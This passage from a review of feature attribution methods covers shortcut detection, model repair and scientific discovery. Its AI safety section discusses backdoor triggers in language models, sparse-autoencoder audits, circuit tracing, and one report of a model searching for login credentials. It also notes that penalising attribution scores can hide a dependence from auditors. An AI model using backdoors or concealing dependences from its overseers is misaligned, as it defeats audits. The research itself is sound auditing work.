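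For their main check, which did not need attribution, Tinauer and colleagues reduced the cut-out brains to black and white, removing the contrast between grey and white matter, and trained new networks on them. These were still right 78.1% to 81.6% of the time, so shape alone is enough for nearly the same accuracy. It's less clear that relying on shape is a fault, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and they chose the black-and-white thresholds so that signs of shrinkage would survive. The networks may be using real signs of disease, traces of the cutting software, or both. Running the trained networks on brains cut out by different software would help distinguish these possibilities.

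### Training a model to ignore a feature

Developers who know about a shortcut can remove it from the data, as the recruits did with the newsgroup words. If that isn't practical, they can penalise the model for responding to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding the input gradient to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For one training example, the loss is

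L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σᵢ (mᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ)² + β Σⱼ θⱼ²

The term ℓ measures the prediction error. The mask mᵢ is 1 for features someone has marked as irrelevant, such as the pixels of a hospital tag, and 0 for the others. The second term therefore grows when the output is sensitive to the tag. The last term keeps the model's weights θⱼ small, and λ and β set the strength of the two penalties. Ross and colleagues report that models trained this way generalise much better when test conditions differ from training conditions.

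This loss can miss a shortcut because it only controls the gradient at the training examples. Suppose a shortcut s is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and the model's output is 3s² − 2s³. The gradient, 6s − 6s², is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero even though changing s from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1.

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) penalise the largest gradient within a distance ε of the example, moving only the masked features. In the example above, with ε = 0.1, the largest slope is 0.54, so the penalty is no longer zero. If the slope stays below δ throughout that region, moving the masked feature by up to ε can't change the output by more than δε. Finding the maximum takes too much computation for large networks, so they offer three approximations. Two search for a large gradient and can miss the largest,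 and the third calculates an upper limit on it. On test data, they report 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, and accuracy about 6 percentage points higher on average. Masks for a fifth of the training examples were enough.

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use attribution to choose which layer of a trained network to edit. They edit that layer so that a picture containing the shortcut produces the same internal activity as a cleaned copy of the picture. To choose the layer, they apply Integrated Gradients to every layer, with the shortcut picture as the baseline and the clean one as the input. By completeness, each layer's scores add up to the same change in output, so the layers can be compared. Yang and colleagues report that a single cleaned picture can be enough. But someone who can produce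 a cleaned picture already knows what the fault is, so attribution helps only with the repair here.

### Does a successful repair vindicate the attribution?

Accuracy on new data can rise after such a repair even if the attribution had not correctly identified the problem. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, two methods trained a model to rely on the regions that people considered important. On a test set where the common answers differ from those in training, published accuracy rose from 40.1% to 46.7% with one method and 49.5% with the other. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) repeated the training with random importance scores, and accuracy also improved, even when the scores changed on every pass through the data. The marked regions can't explain that improvement. The penalty added during training probably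 just stopped the model from fitting the training answers too closely.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion using masks drawn by experts. Training with the masks improved performance on data that differed from the training data, but how well a model generalised was not strongly linked to how far its attributions had moved towards the areas the experts had marked.

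Higher accuracy shows that the penalty helped, but showing why requires a control. A developer could train one model with the correct mask, one with a random mask of the same size and one with no mask, then add and remove the hospital tag on new images. If only the correct mask makes the output less sensitive to the tag, the penalty worked by removing the shortcut. This still wouldn't show that a heatmap could have found the tag, because a person drew the mask.

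*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) applies this kind of control to regions found by attribution. Covering the regions it identifies as relevant to the task lowered performance on every dataset, while covering the supposed shortcut regions lowered it less or slightly improved it. The comparison also includes random regions. This is better evidence about the attributions than a rise in accuracy after retraining.

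A developer also cannot use a clean heatmap as proof that the repair worked. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) cites work by Dimanov and colleagues in which a model's reported reliance on a protected attribute fell sharply while its outputs barely changed. Training that penalises an attribution score rewards any change that lowers the score, including changes that hide the dependence. After such training, the developer needs to test the model by changing the feature itself.

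### The cases nobody publishes

The published cases show that attribution can find real faults, but they can't show how often it does, because unsuccessful attempts are less likely to be published. Finding that a model's success depends on a watermark makes an interesting paper, but a team usually doesn't have one if it studies heatmaps for a week and finds nothing, or if it erases a highlighted watermark and the output doesn't change.

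Published success stories don't show how often attribution exposes a shortcut, or how many false leads teams followed up. Suppose that 200 models contain a shortcut and 20 success stories are published. Attribution may have exposed 20 of the shortcuts (a 10% success rate), with every team publishing, or 160 (80%), with one team in eight publishing.

Most of the cases above also come from people with a stake in the method. Ribeiro and colleagues invented LIME, and DeGrave and colleagues' laboratory helped to develop Expected Gradients. Three of the researchers behind the horse case also worked on the defect detector case, and both cases used LRP or extensions of it, which members of the group had helped to create. Inventors know their method well and have reason to keep looking until it finds something. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and most of them include an intervention that anyone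 can repeat. Authors can also be selective within a paper, because they choose which images to print and, as Achara and colleagues point out, most such analyses are qualitative and go image by image.

Researchers do publish failures when these support another claim. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports patch shortcuts that ordinary heatmaps did not expose, to argue for its own method. Lapuschkin and colleagues mention that they had missed the filled edges by eye because SpRAy then found them. Practitioners' favourable reports can also leave out failures, since someone whose heatmaps missed a fault may never learn of it and may still remember the heatmaps as helpful.

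The case reports leave out false alarms and missed faults, but an organisation that audits many models could measure both. It would have to record every suspicion that a heatmap raised, test each one with an intervention, and list the faults that were later found in some other way. The share of suspicions that failed the test would give the false alarm rate, and the faults found later would give a lower limit on the number of misses.

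## Documented cases in science

A developer can confirm a suspected fault in a model by changing the input and watching the output. Scientists who use attribution need more than that, because their findings are about numbers, cells or molecules rather than the model. In the best-known successes, researchers used attribution to decide where to look, then established the result with a proof or a laboratory experiment.

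### The signature of a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians compare knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop. Some come from algebra, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural "hyperbolic" shape with its own volume and lengths. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and university mathematicians, looked for a link between the algebraic and geometric invariants.

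They trained a small neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, against 25% for a baseline, and it was never off by more than 2. The geometry therefore carried information about the signature. To see which invariants mattered, they gave each one the score

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the loss, the network's prediction error on one knot. Three inputs scored highest, and all of them describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot. One is the length λ of a loop that runs along the knot. The others are the real part a and the imaginary part b of a complex number μ, which describes a loop around the strand.

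On their own, the scores were weak evidence. The paper describes dividing each feature by its variance. If the researchers did this instead of dividing by the standard deviation, a feature with a standard deviation of 3 scored three times as high as it should have. But they also tested the three inputs directly by training a new network on them alone, and it did as well as the first one. This shows that the three inputs were enough, though other sets might have done as well.

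The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new invariant, the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λa / (a² + b²)

The signature was roughly half the slope. For example, with λ = 16 and a = b = 1, the slope is 8 and the predicted signature is 4. A linear model with the slope as its only input again reached 78%, so the slope captured everything the network had extracted from the geometry. Attribution had identified the quantities used to calculate the slope, but not the formula that combines them.

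The first conjecture was that, for every hyperbolic knot with signature σ,

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large datasets supported it. The researchers then built about 36,000 unusual knots from braids to try to refute it, and some of these were counterexamples. The corrected statement, for which Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the proof, is

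|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

where r is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. This invariant had one of the next-highest scores, so attribution may have helped with the correction as well.

The network, the attribution and a large number of examples had all been consistent with a false statement. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that the network's opacity does no harm in this case because the network's output plays no role in justifying the theorem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) likewise treats gradient scores as indirect inferences from a model's behaviour that only a proof can confirm.

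*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) argues that the mathematicians probably could have used conventional statistics instead of a neural network, since the relationship is simple and involves only a few of about twelve features. Whether that is right depends on the statistical method. The mirror image of a knot has the opposite signature and the opposite a, but the same λ and b. In a collection where mirror images are equally common, λ and b therefore have no correlation with the signature, and testing one feature at a time would find only a. A stepwise search, which starts with the best single feature and then twice adds the most helpful remaining one, would probably have found all three. It would require training 12 + 11 + 10 = 33 models, which is quite feasible. Davis therefore seems right that this result didn't depend on gradients, although the review doesn't test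 the conventional approach.

### A pattern in graphs of permutations

Attribution mattered more for the second result in the same paper. A permutation is an ordering of N objects. Certain pairs of permutations have a graph called a Bruhat interval. Its nodes are the permutations that lie between the two, and an edge joins two nodes when swapping a pair of objects turns one into the other. Each such pair also has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the theory of symmetry. The combinatorial invariance conjecture, from the 1980s, holds that the graph determines the polynomial even without its labels. Some of the graphs have more than 360,000 nodes, so it is hard to develop an intuition for them.

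Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled graph. Its accuracy was between 63% and 98%, depending on the coefficient, and rose to at least 95.6% when they gave it only a part of the graph suggested by earlier work. They then kept the nodes whose gradients were in the top 1% and counted the kinds of edges between them. Extremal edges, which exchange the first or last object with another, were more common there than in the graphs as a whole, and edges that exchange neighbouring objects were less common. The pattern persisted when they retrained the network ten times, although the network's input did not include the labels that distinguish these edges.

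Nobody had expected extremal edges to stand out. Thinking about them led the mathematicians to a theorem that every interval divides naturally into a hypercube, built from extremal edges, and a smaller interval, and that the polynomial can be calculated from these two parts. Davis accepts that ordinary statistics could not have replaced the network here, given the huge number of inputs.

A comparison with a network with random weights is missing. Such a network might also have larger gradients in some parts of the graph, because the inputs at each node were the numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. The pattern appeared in predictions of the more complicated coefficients, which is some evidence that it came from what the network had learned. If it didn't, the theorem would still be true, but the mathematicians would have found it by luck.

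The theorem guarantees only that one suitable division exists and gives no way to find it without the labels, so it did not settle the conjecture. The researchers therefore conjectured that every such division gives the right polynomial, and checked this on about three million intervals. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (Barkley and Gaetz, 2024) proved the new conjecture for intervals that start at the original, unshuffled ordering. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (May 2026) still described the approach as very promising.

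In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Caselli and Marietti (2026), in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*, report that one of them contains a claimed proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture, which had been the main motivation for their work. They leave open whether the proof is correct. If it is correct and doesn't use hypercubes, the lasting contribution of attribution here is the 2021 theorem.

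### From scores to DNA motifs

Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that bind to short DNA sequences called motifs. Biologists know many motifs but much less about how their arrangement affects binding. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) measured where the transcription factors Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 bind in mouse embryonic stem cells, then trained a network, BPNet, to predict the binding at each position from 1,000 bases of DNA. The positions it predicted for binding peaks matched the measurements about as closely as repeated experiments matched each other, but it was much worse at predicting the total amount of binding.

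They scored the bases with DeepLIFT, which passes the output back through the network much as LRP does but compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. A second program, TF-MoDISco, collected the high-scoring stretches of DNA, aligned them and grouped similar ones into 51 motifs. For each motif, it calculated how often each base occurs at each position and how much each base contributes to the prediction on average.

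The difference between these summaries was useful for 18 unusually long motifs, each more than 40 bases. Most of them overlapped with repeats, DNA that has copied itself around the genome. Copies of a repeat share nearly all their bases, so the frequencies made the whole stretch look important, but the contribution scores showed which short part predicts binding. From the other 33 motifs, which included near-duplicates, Avsec and colleagues chose 11 for further study.

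They also compared their list of motif locations with those from MEME and HOMER, established programs that search for unusually frequent sequences. In parts of the genome BPNet had not been trained on, its list matched the measured binding better. A more independent test used a separate dataset from other researchers, who had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from cells. The DNA regions that changed most contained more of BPNet's top-ranked motif locations than of those from MEME or HOMER. The advantage depended on training the network on detailed binding profiles, so it was not due to attribution alone.

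Around Nanog's motif, A and T bases contributed to the predictions at intervals of about 10.5 bases, one full turn of the DNA helix. The base frequencies did not have this pattern. The spacing of the contributions suggested that Nanog binds best when several helpful sequences lie on the same side of the helix. The distances between motifs in the genome had the same period, but Avsec and colleagues had located those motifs with the attribution scores, so this was not an independent check. The measured binding is better evidence, because Nanog bound more strongly on average when its motifs were at the preferred distances.

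To study interactions between proteins, the researchers went beyond attribution and experimented on the model. They inserted one motif into random DNA, added a second at various distances and recorded the change in predicted binding. A Sox2 motif increased predicted Nanog binding, but a Nanog motif did not increase predicted Sox2 binding. They then tested this in living cells, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two bases in either the Sox2 or the Nanog motif of one genomic region. As the model had predicted, damaging the Sox2 motif greatly reduced Nanog binding nearby, while damaging the Nanog motif left Sox2 binding unchanged.

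That experiment establishes the one-way influence in one region, with three independently edited cell lines for each mutation. It doesn't directly test the effect of spacing, because changing bases doesn't alter the distances between motifs. Inserting five bases between two motifs would turn one of them about halfway round the helix. If the explanation is right, this should weaken Nanog binding, while inserting ten or eleven bases should largely preserve it.

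### Sequence models since BPNet

Biologists now use the same procedure routinely. For *JASPAR 2026*, the latest version of a database of transcription factor motifs, researchers trained a BPNet model on each of many human datasets and extracted motifs with DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. They kept motifs for 240 transcription factors after checking them against evidence from experiments outside cells. This check makes the entries more reliable, but it probably excludes new motifs that lack such evidence. In another common use, *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* labelled motifs by their similarity to known ones and by the measured binding, then used the motif locations to choose stretches of DNA for experiments on gene activity.

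A faithful attribution can mislead biologists if the model has learned a quirk of the measurement. Many experiments use an enzyme to cut DNA, and the enzyme prefers some sequences to others. A network trained on the results may learn these preferences, and the sequences with high attribution scores then reflect the enzyme instead of the cell. Avsec and colleagues gave BPNet a control measurement to account for such effects during training. *ChromBPNet* (Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues, 2025) models chromatin accessibility, or how open the DNA is to proteins, and separates the enzyme's bias from the biology.

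Gradients on DNA have a further problem, which comes from how computers represent the sequence. A network receives four numbers for each position, one for each possible base. The base that is present gets a 1 and the others get a 0, so the numbers always add up to 1. For example, one model might give A a weight of 2 and the other bases a weight of 0, while a second gives A a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 3, then subtracts 3 from the total. The gradient for A is 2 in the first model and 5 in the second, but both models give the same output for every possible DNA sequence, so training can't remove the difference.

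A simple correction is to subtract the average of the four gradients at each position. In both models, the corrected score is 1.5 for A and −0.5 for each other base. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem if its baseline is a DNA sequence, because the extra 3 cancels when one base replaces another. The 3 does not cancel if the baseline is all zeros, which isn't a DNA sequence.

### Fragments of antibiotics

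The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes a 2024 Nature paper by Wong and colleagues as a significant advance over earlier "black-box" searches for antibiotics. The team measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells. They trained graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict both effects, then applied the networks to about 12 million other compounds.

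For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, the researchers then looked for a "rationale", a small part of the molecule that the network still predicts to be active on its own. An algorithm tries many ways of cutting the molecule down and keeps the fragments with high predicted activity. This is the reverse of occlusion, which removes one part and measures how much the prediction drops.

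Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in chemical classes identified from the rationales. Laboratory and animal tests showed that one class worked against strains resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, was slow to provoke new resistance, and reduced infections in mice. The rationales helped to sort a long list of separate predictions into groups of related molecules that chemists could investigate together.

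It's harder to say how much the rationales improved the search. They came from compounds that the network rated highly, so active compounds could be common in those classes because the network's predictions were good. A better test would take compounds with equally high predictions and check whether those with a shared rationale are active more often. Earlier researchers had also found an antibiotic, halicin, using a neural network without explanations. The review criticizes that discovery for lacking a mechanistic explanation, but a rationale doesn't explain what a molecule does to a bacterium either. It only shows which atoms the network associates with activity.

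### Scores near zero in a study of clinical trials

Cancer trials usually exclude many patients through eligibility criteria such as limits on laboratory values. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which criteria matter. They treated the criteria as players and the trial's hazard ratio for survival, which compares the death rate of treated patients with that of the control group, as the payoff. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* quotes them as interpreting Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion "had no effect on the hazard ratio".

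An invented trial with two criteria, A and B, shows why this doesn't follow.

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.70 |
| B only | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.80 |

Adding criterion A first lowers the hazard ratio by 0.10, and adding it after criterion B raises the ratio by 0.10. A's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, and B's is also zero. Yet dropping A from a trial that uses both criteria lowers the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.70.

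The opposite mistake is also possible. If the ratio were 0.70 whenever the trial applied at least one of the two criteria, each criterion would have a Shapley value of −0.05, but dropping only one of them would not change the ratio.

Exact cancellation is unlikely in real data, but approximate cancellation is enough to produce a value near zero. With ten criteria, each Shapley value averages over 512 combinations of the others, only one of which matters for a particular trial. The general impossibility theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it assumes features that can take more than a few values and a criterion is either applied or not, but the small example still refutes the inference.

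Someone who wants to know whether a trial can drop a criterion should compare the hazard ratios with and without it. This takes little extra work, because calculating Shapley values already involves computing the ratio for many sets of criteria. Liu and colleagues also calculated the hazard ratio for a broadened set of criteria, which supports relaxing the criteria much better than the Shapley values do.

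### When a score seems to describe a cause

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey write that confusing attribution with causal effect is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. They say most methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and even more rarely satisfy. "Associations" is slightly misleading for gradients and interventional SHAP, which measure how changing the model's input affects its output, but not the effect of making the same change in a patient.

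Researchers can make this mistake in several ways in medical studies of treatments, because they train different models for different purposes. In *ConfoundingSHAP*, Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) distinguish what SHAP scores mean for each model. The table adds a tempting misreading for each.

| The model predicts | A high score means that the feature helps predict | It does not show that the feature |
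|---|---|---|
| Who receives the treatment | Doctors' decisions | Affects the outcome |
| The outcome under one treatment | Which patients do well or badly | Changes how much a patient benefits |
| The benefit of the treatment | Which patients benefit more or less | Biases a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients |

The last row matters when researchers choose which differences between patients to adjust for. Suppose that untreated patients survive 10 months if their disease is mild and 6 if it is severe, and that the treatment adds 2 months for everyone. Severity doesn't affect the benefit, so a model of the benefit gives it a SHAP score of zero. But if 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones have severe disease, average survival is 8.8 months with treatment and 9.2 without. A researcher who didn't adjust for severity because its score was zero would wrongly conclude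 that the treatment shortens survival.

Brockschmidt and colleagues propose applying Shapley values to the bias itself, so that a feature's score reflects how much bias disappears when researchers adjust for it. This measures the right quantity, but only for features in the dataset, because the method assumes that the estimate adjusted for all of them is correct. As in the clinical trial example, a score of zero can result from effects that cancel.

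### Rankings that depend on the method

Scientists who use attribution to choose what to study next also need to know whether another method would have led them to a different choice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between pairs of explanations of the same prediction.

*Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* gives an example of such disagreement. The researchers trained a network on measurements of how strongly short pieces of DNA activate a gene. They then compared its DeepLIFT scores with scores that an earlier study had calculated from the same experiment in a different way. Of about 328,000 places where a known motif occurs, at least one method picked out 51,730 as significant, but both methods picked out only 10,556.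 On average, each method therefore picked out about 31,000 places, roughly a third of which the other method also picked out.

The overlap was four times what chance would produce, so the methods detected something in common. But a biologist with money to test a few hundred places would choose largely different ones depending on the method. Neither list is known to be correct, so the comparison can't show which would waste less money.

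The successful studies dealt with part of this problem. Davies and colleagues averaged over ten networks because, they report, the edges that appear important in a single network change with its random starting weights. Avsec and colleagues trained five models on different parts of their data and recovered the same main motifs. These checks guard against results that depend on a single training run, but they don't show whether a different attribution method would have led to the same hypotheses.

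### What made the successes possible

All the successful cases shared three favourable conditions. The models predicted well, so their behaviour was worth explaining. The features also had scientific meaning in themselves. A mathematician can do algebra with a length, and a biologist can change a base, but it's much less clear what either could do with a high score for one pixel. Finally, someone could check the resulting idea without relying on the attribution.

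The direction of influence was also clear, because binding a protein doesn't change the DNA sequence and killing a bacterium doesn't change the drug's structure. The mathematical cases don't involve causation. In patient records, however, illness affects blood tests, treatments and behaviour, all of which may be features in the model. A researcher who finds a high score for one of these features has to rule out many more explanations, including colliders and suppressors.

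Martin and Haufe cite Wong and colleagues among the hopes for scientific discovery through attribution. They call it an illusion that attributions are free of spurious patterns and have a clear meaning, unless researchers bring in causal knowledge. That seems right for someone who wants to draw conclusions directly from the scores, but it is too demanding for someone who wants hypotheses, because a laboratory can tolerate many spurious ones if testing is cheap. Wong and colleagues could obtain compounds that contained a high-scoring fragment and see whether they killed bacteria, without first knowing why the fragment scored highly.

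The value of attribution then depends on how much testing it saves compared with a simpler way of choosing what to test. The saving was small with a dozen knot invariants, but it is much larger for DNA. Changing each base in a 1,000-base region to each of the three alternatives takes 3,000 runs of the model, and BPNet's data contained 147,974 such regions, so a complete search would take about 444 million runs. DeepLIFT scores all the bases in a region at once for a given output. Researchers can run the slower search on a sample of regions to check whether the DeepLIFT scores missed anything.

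Of these cases, only the comparison with MEME and HOMER measured an advantage over established tools, and it tested a new model and attribution together. To isolate attribution's contribution in a drug search, a laboratory could choose half of its compounds by predicted activity alone and half with the help of rationales. A study of 283 compounds would be useful only if the difference were large. If rationales doubled the share of active compounds from 10% to 20%, the study would have about a two-thirds chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

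## Evidence and arguments on AI safety

A laboratory test can show a chemist that attribution has pointed to the wrong molecule. Safety researchers often have no such test, because the behaviour they worry about may be rare or may not have happened yet. They want to use attribution to find dangerous behaviour before it occurs, to support claims that a model does not rely on something, such as a user's nationality, and to explain failures already seen, which is the use best supported by evidence.

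### Finding dangerous behaviour before it occurs

Casper and colleagues, who tested 16 attribution methods on hidden triggers, also object more generally that an attribution describes a model's output on a particular input, so someone must have that input first. Suppose a language model gives dangerous advice whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. If none of an inspector's 10,000 test prompts contains the phrase, the inspector can learn nothing about it from their attributions, even if those are perfectly faithful. If one prompt does contain it, the inspector can discover the problem by reading the model's answer.

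This argument is strongest when the fault shows in the output, and weaker when the output is right for a bad reason. The classifier that relied on a photographer's tag labelled its horse pictures correctly, but the heatmaps suggested that it would fail on pictures without the tag. Attribution can therefore warn of failures on inputs that nobody has collected, as long as the available inputs contain the feature responsible.

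Attribution can also guide a search for new inputs that make a model fail. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues gave people scores for the words in a text to help them rewrite it so that a language classifier would make a mistake. This worked, but it took a lot of human effort and could only explore variations on an existing text, and the researchers thought it would be hard to scale up. Language models could now do much of the work that people did, which makes an automated version more plausible.

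Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, come close to testing a search for an unknown trigger. They study Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers trained them to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of three Latin words. The switch is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous behaviour. They use sparse autoencoders to break the models' internal activity into features. In one experiment, they remove all text containing the triggers from the autoencoders' training data, to imitate an auditor who suspects a trigger but doesn't know what it is.

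In the eight-billion-parameter model, amplifying one of the resulting features made it continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time. Amplifying another produced German 93% of the time. An auditor could learn from this that something inside the model switches its language, as expected in a multilingual model, but not that three Latin words trigger the switch. The audit was also only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. Antoun and colleagues conclude that tracing how the trigger leads to the behaviour requires comparisons that include the trigger, which supports Casper and colleagues' objection.

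### Attribution to words and to internal features

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of a response y to a prompt x is therefore a sum:

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

An inspector can calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to each word of the response and add up the results. But this calculation holds the response fixed, so it misses part of the prompt's influence. Suppose the Latin words make the first word of the response French, and each later word is French mainly because the text before it is French. The attribution for the fiftieth word then assigns most of the credit to the 49 French words before it and almost none to the Latin words, even though the whole response would have been in English without the Latin words. To measure their full effect, the inspector has to delete them and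 let the model write a new response.

Scores for words also don't show what the model did with them, so much recent safety work attributes outputs to internal features instead. In circuit tracing, a common method, researchers replace some of the network's components with transcoders, which imitate a component's output using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph that links the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidates for the next word. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), the weight of a link depends on the source feature's activity and its linear influence on the target. The weight is usually the product of the two, so a feature with an activity of 3 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 1.5.

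The graph describes the imitation, so its predictions may be wrong for the original network. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies a similar method to an image generator, checks for this by switching off one feature at a time in the original and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) reports a simpler check on a language model, in which switching off the features and links that circuit tracing had picked out changed the output much more than switching off random ones.

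Beating random features may be easy, because most features are inactive on any one prompt and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* shows how much this can matter. For a linear classifier, SHAP scores for a single sentence had an average correlation of 0.41 with the size of the measured effects, while scores averaged over many sentences had a correlation of −0.27. Among features active in the sentence, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29 respectively, so the single-sentence scores had seemed better largely because they distinguished active features from inactive ones.

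### Do high scores identify what controls the behaviour?

The same paper, from October 2026, contains the most direct test of SHAP on a language model's internal features, and its results are mostly negative. Only six of the 15 associations between attribution scores and measured effects in the main test passed the stricter threshold that researchers use when they test many associations at once, because some will look significant by chance. For the linear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method reduce to the same formula, so three of the six are the same result. When the researchers repeated the test on random groups of 20 features, none of the associations passed once they corrected for all the repetitions.

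For the neural classifier, the attribution methods' rankings agreed much better with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. An auditor who runs several methods and trusts the features they agree on may therefore be trusting an error the methods share.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They removed the only word that expressed a positive or negative opinion from some sentences, and added an opinionated clause to the end of neutral ones. They then calculated AUROC, here the probability that a feature affected by the edit gets a higher score than one that isn't.

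| Scores | Added opinion | Removed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Weights of the classifier | 0.610 | 0.503 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the methods recovered added opinions fairly well and removed ones hardly at all. The removals did affect the language model's output, which moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. The paper concludes that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

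The averaged scores can't support that conclusion, because they don't depend on the sentence. Reversing the pairs with an added clause, so that the edit removes the clause instead, would change the same features. The averaged scores would rank those features as before, and AUROC would still be 0.792. The drop to 0.509 must therefore come from some other difference between the two kinds of edit, probably position. The researchers recorded features at the last word of each sentence, which is where they added the clauses, but a removed word could have been anywhere in the sentence.

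There is a better reason to expect the asymmetry in scores calculated on individual sentences. In a linear classifier, a feature's SHAP score is its weight β times the difference between its activity and its average activity. Suppose a feature has an activity of 2 in 5% of sentences and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.1. Its score is 1.9β when it is present and −0.1β when it is absent, a 19-fold difference in magnitude. Analysing the same pairs of sentences in both directions would show how much of the measured asymmetry comes from this effect.

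Antoun and colleagues show that a feature can indicate a behaviour very reliably without controlling it. The table gives results for the French trigger in the larger Gaperon model. The F1 score measures how well the best feature distinguishes triggered prompts from others. The residual stream is the running total of activity that every layer adds to.

| Where the features are | F1 | French responses when researchers amplify a feature, no trigger | French responses when they switch features off, trigger present |
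|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | Fall from 82% to 3% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 1.000 | 1% | Do not fall |
| Layer 31, residual stream | 0.32 | At most 3% | Rise from 71% to 77% |

The attention feature identifies triggered prompts perfectly, but changing it has no useful effect. The result for layer 31 counts more against attribution, because a gradient-based method marked the top features there as causes of the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues think that the output language is already set to French by this late layer, and that the features reflect this. The gradient may still be correct, since it measures only whether each feature slightly raises the scores of a few French words, and a feature may do that without being able to change the language of a whole response.

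A feature that passes one intervention test may fail another. With the German trigger, switching off selected features at layer 15 cut German responses from 92% to zero, but in a survey of all the layers, amplifying a feature never produced German more than 1% of the time. The first result would satisfy a developer who wants to suppress the behaviour, but not someone who wants to know what is enough to cause it.

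A feature's meaning can also suggest the wrong direction for its effect. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a feature for unsafe or risky code that was active while the model searched for login credentials. Amplifying the feature at high strengths made the model give up the search and refuse the task rather than become more reckless, apparently because the feature represents both the action and the fact that it is bad.

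The best recent result comes from a method that learns its scores from interventions. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of prompts that have different answers. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring components of the model largely unchanged, and replaces the activity of the others with their activity on the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the model's answer to the first prompt. Because k varies, the scores learned this way rank components by importance for both small and large sets.

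The method came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps different shares of the model's components, from 0.1% to all of them, and measures how strongly the remaining model favours the original answer compared with the full model. A selection that matched the full model's preference exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components often favour the answer much more strongly than the full model does, probably because the method drops components that favour the other answer. The selection is useful for finding what produces an answer, but it doesn't accurately describe the whole computation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can exceed 1, and their method also did well on a second measure, which counts how often the remaining model still favours the right answer.

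They also point out that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't cover their method. The method produces an order rather than scores with a meaningful total, and it lets the user define the question in advance, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But it needs prompts that trigger the behaviour, so Casper and colleagues' objection still applies.

### Explaining a failure that someone has seen

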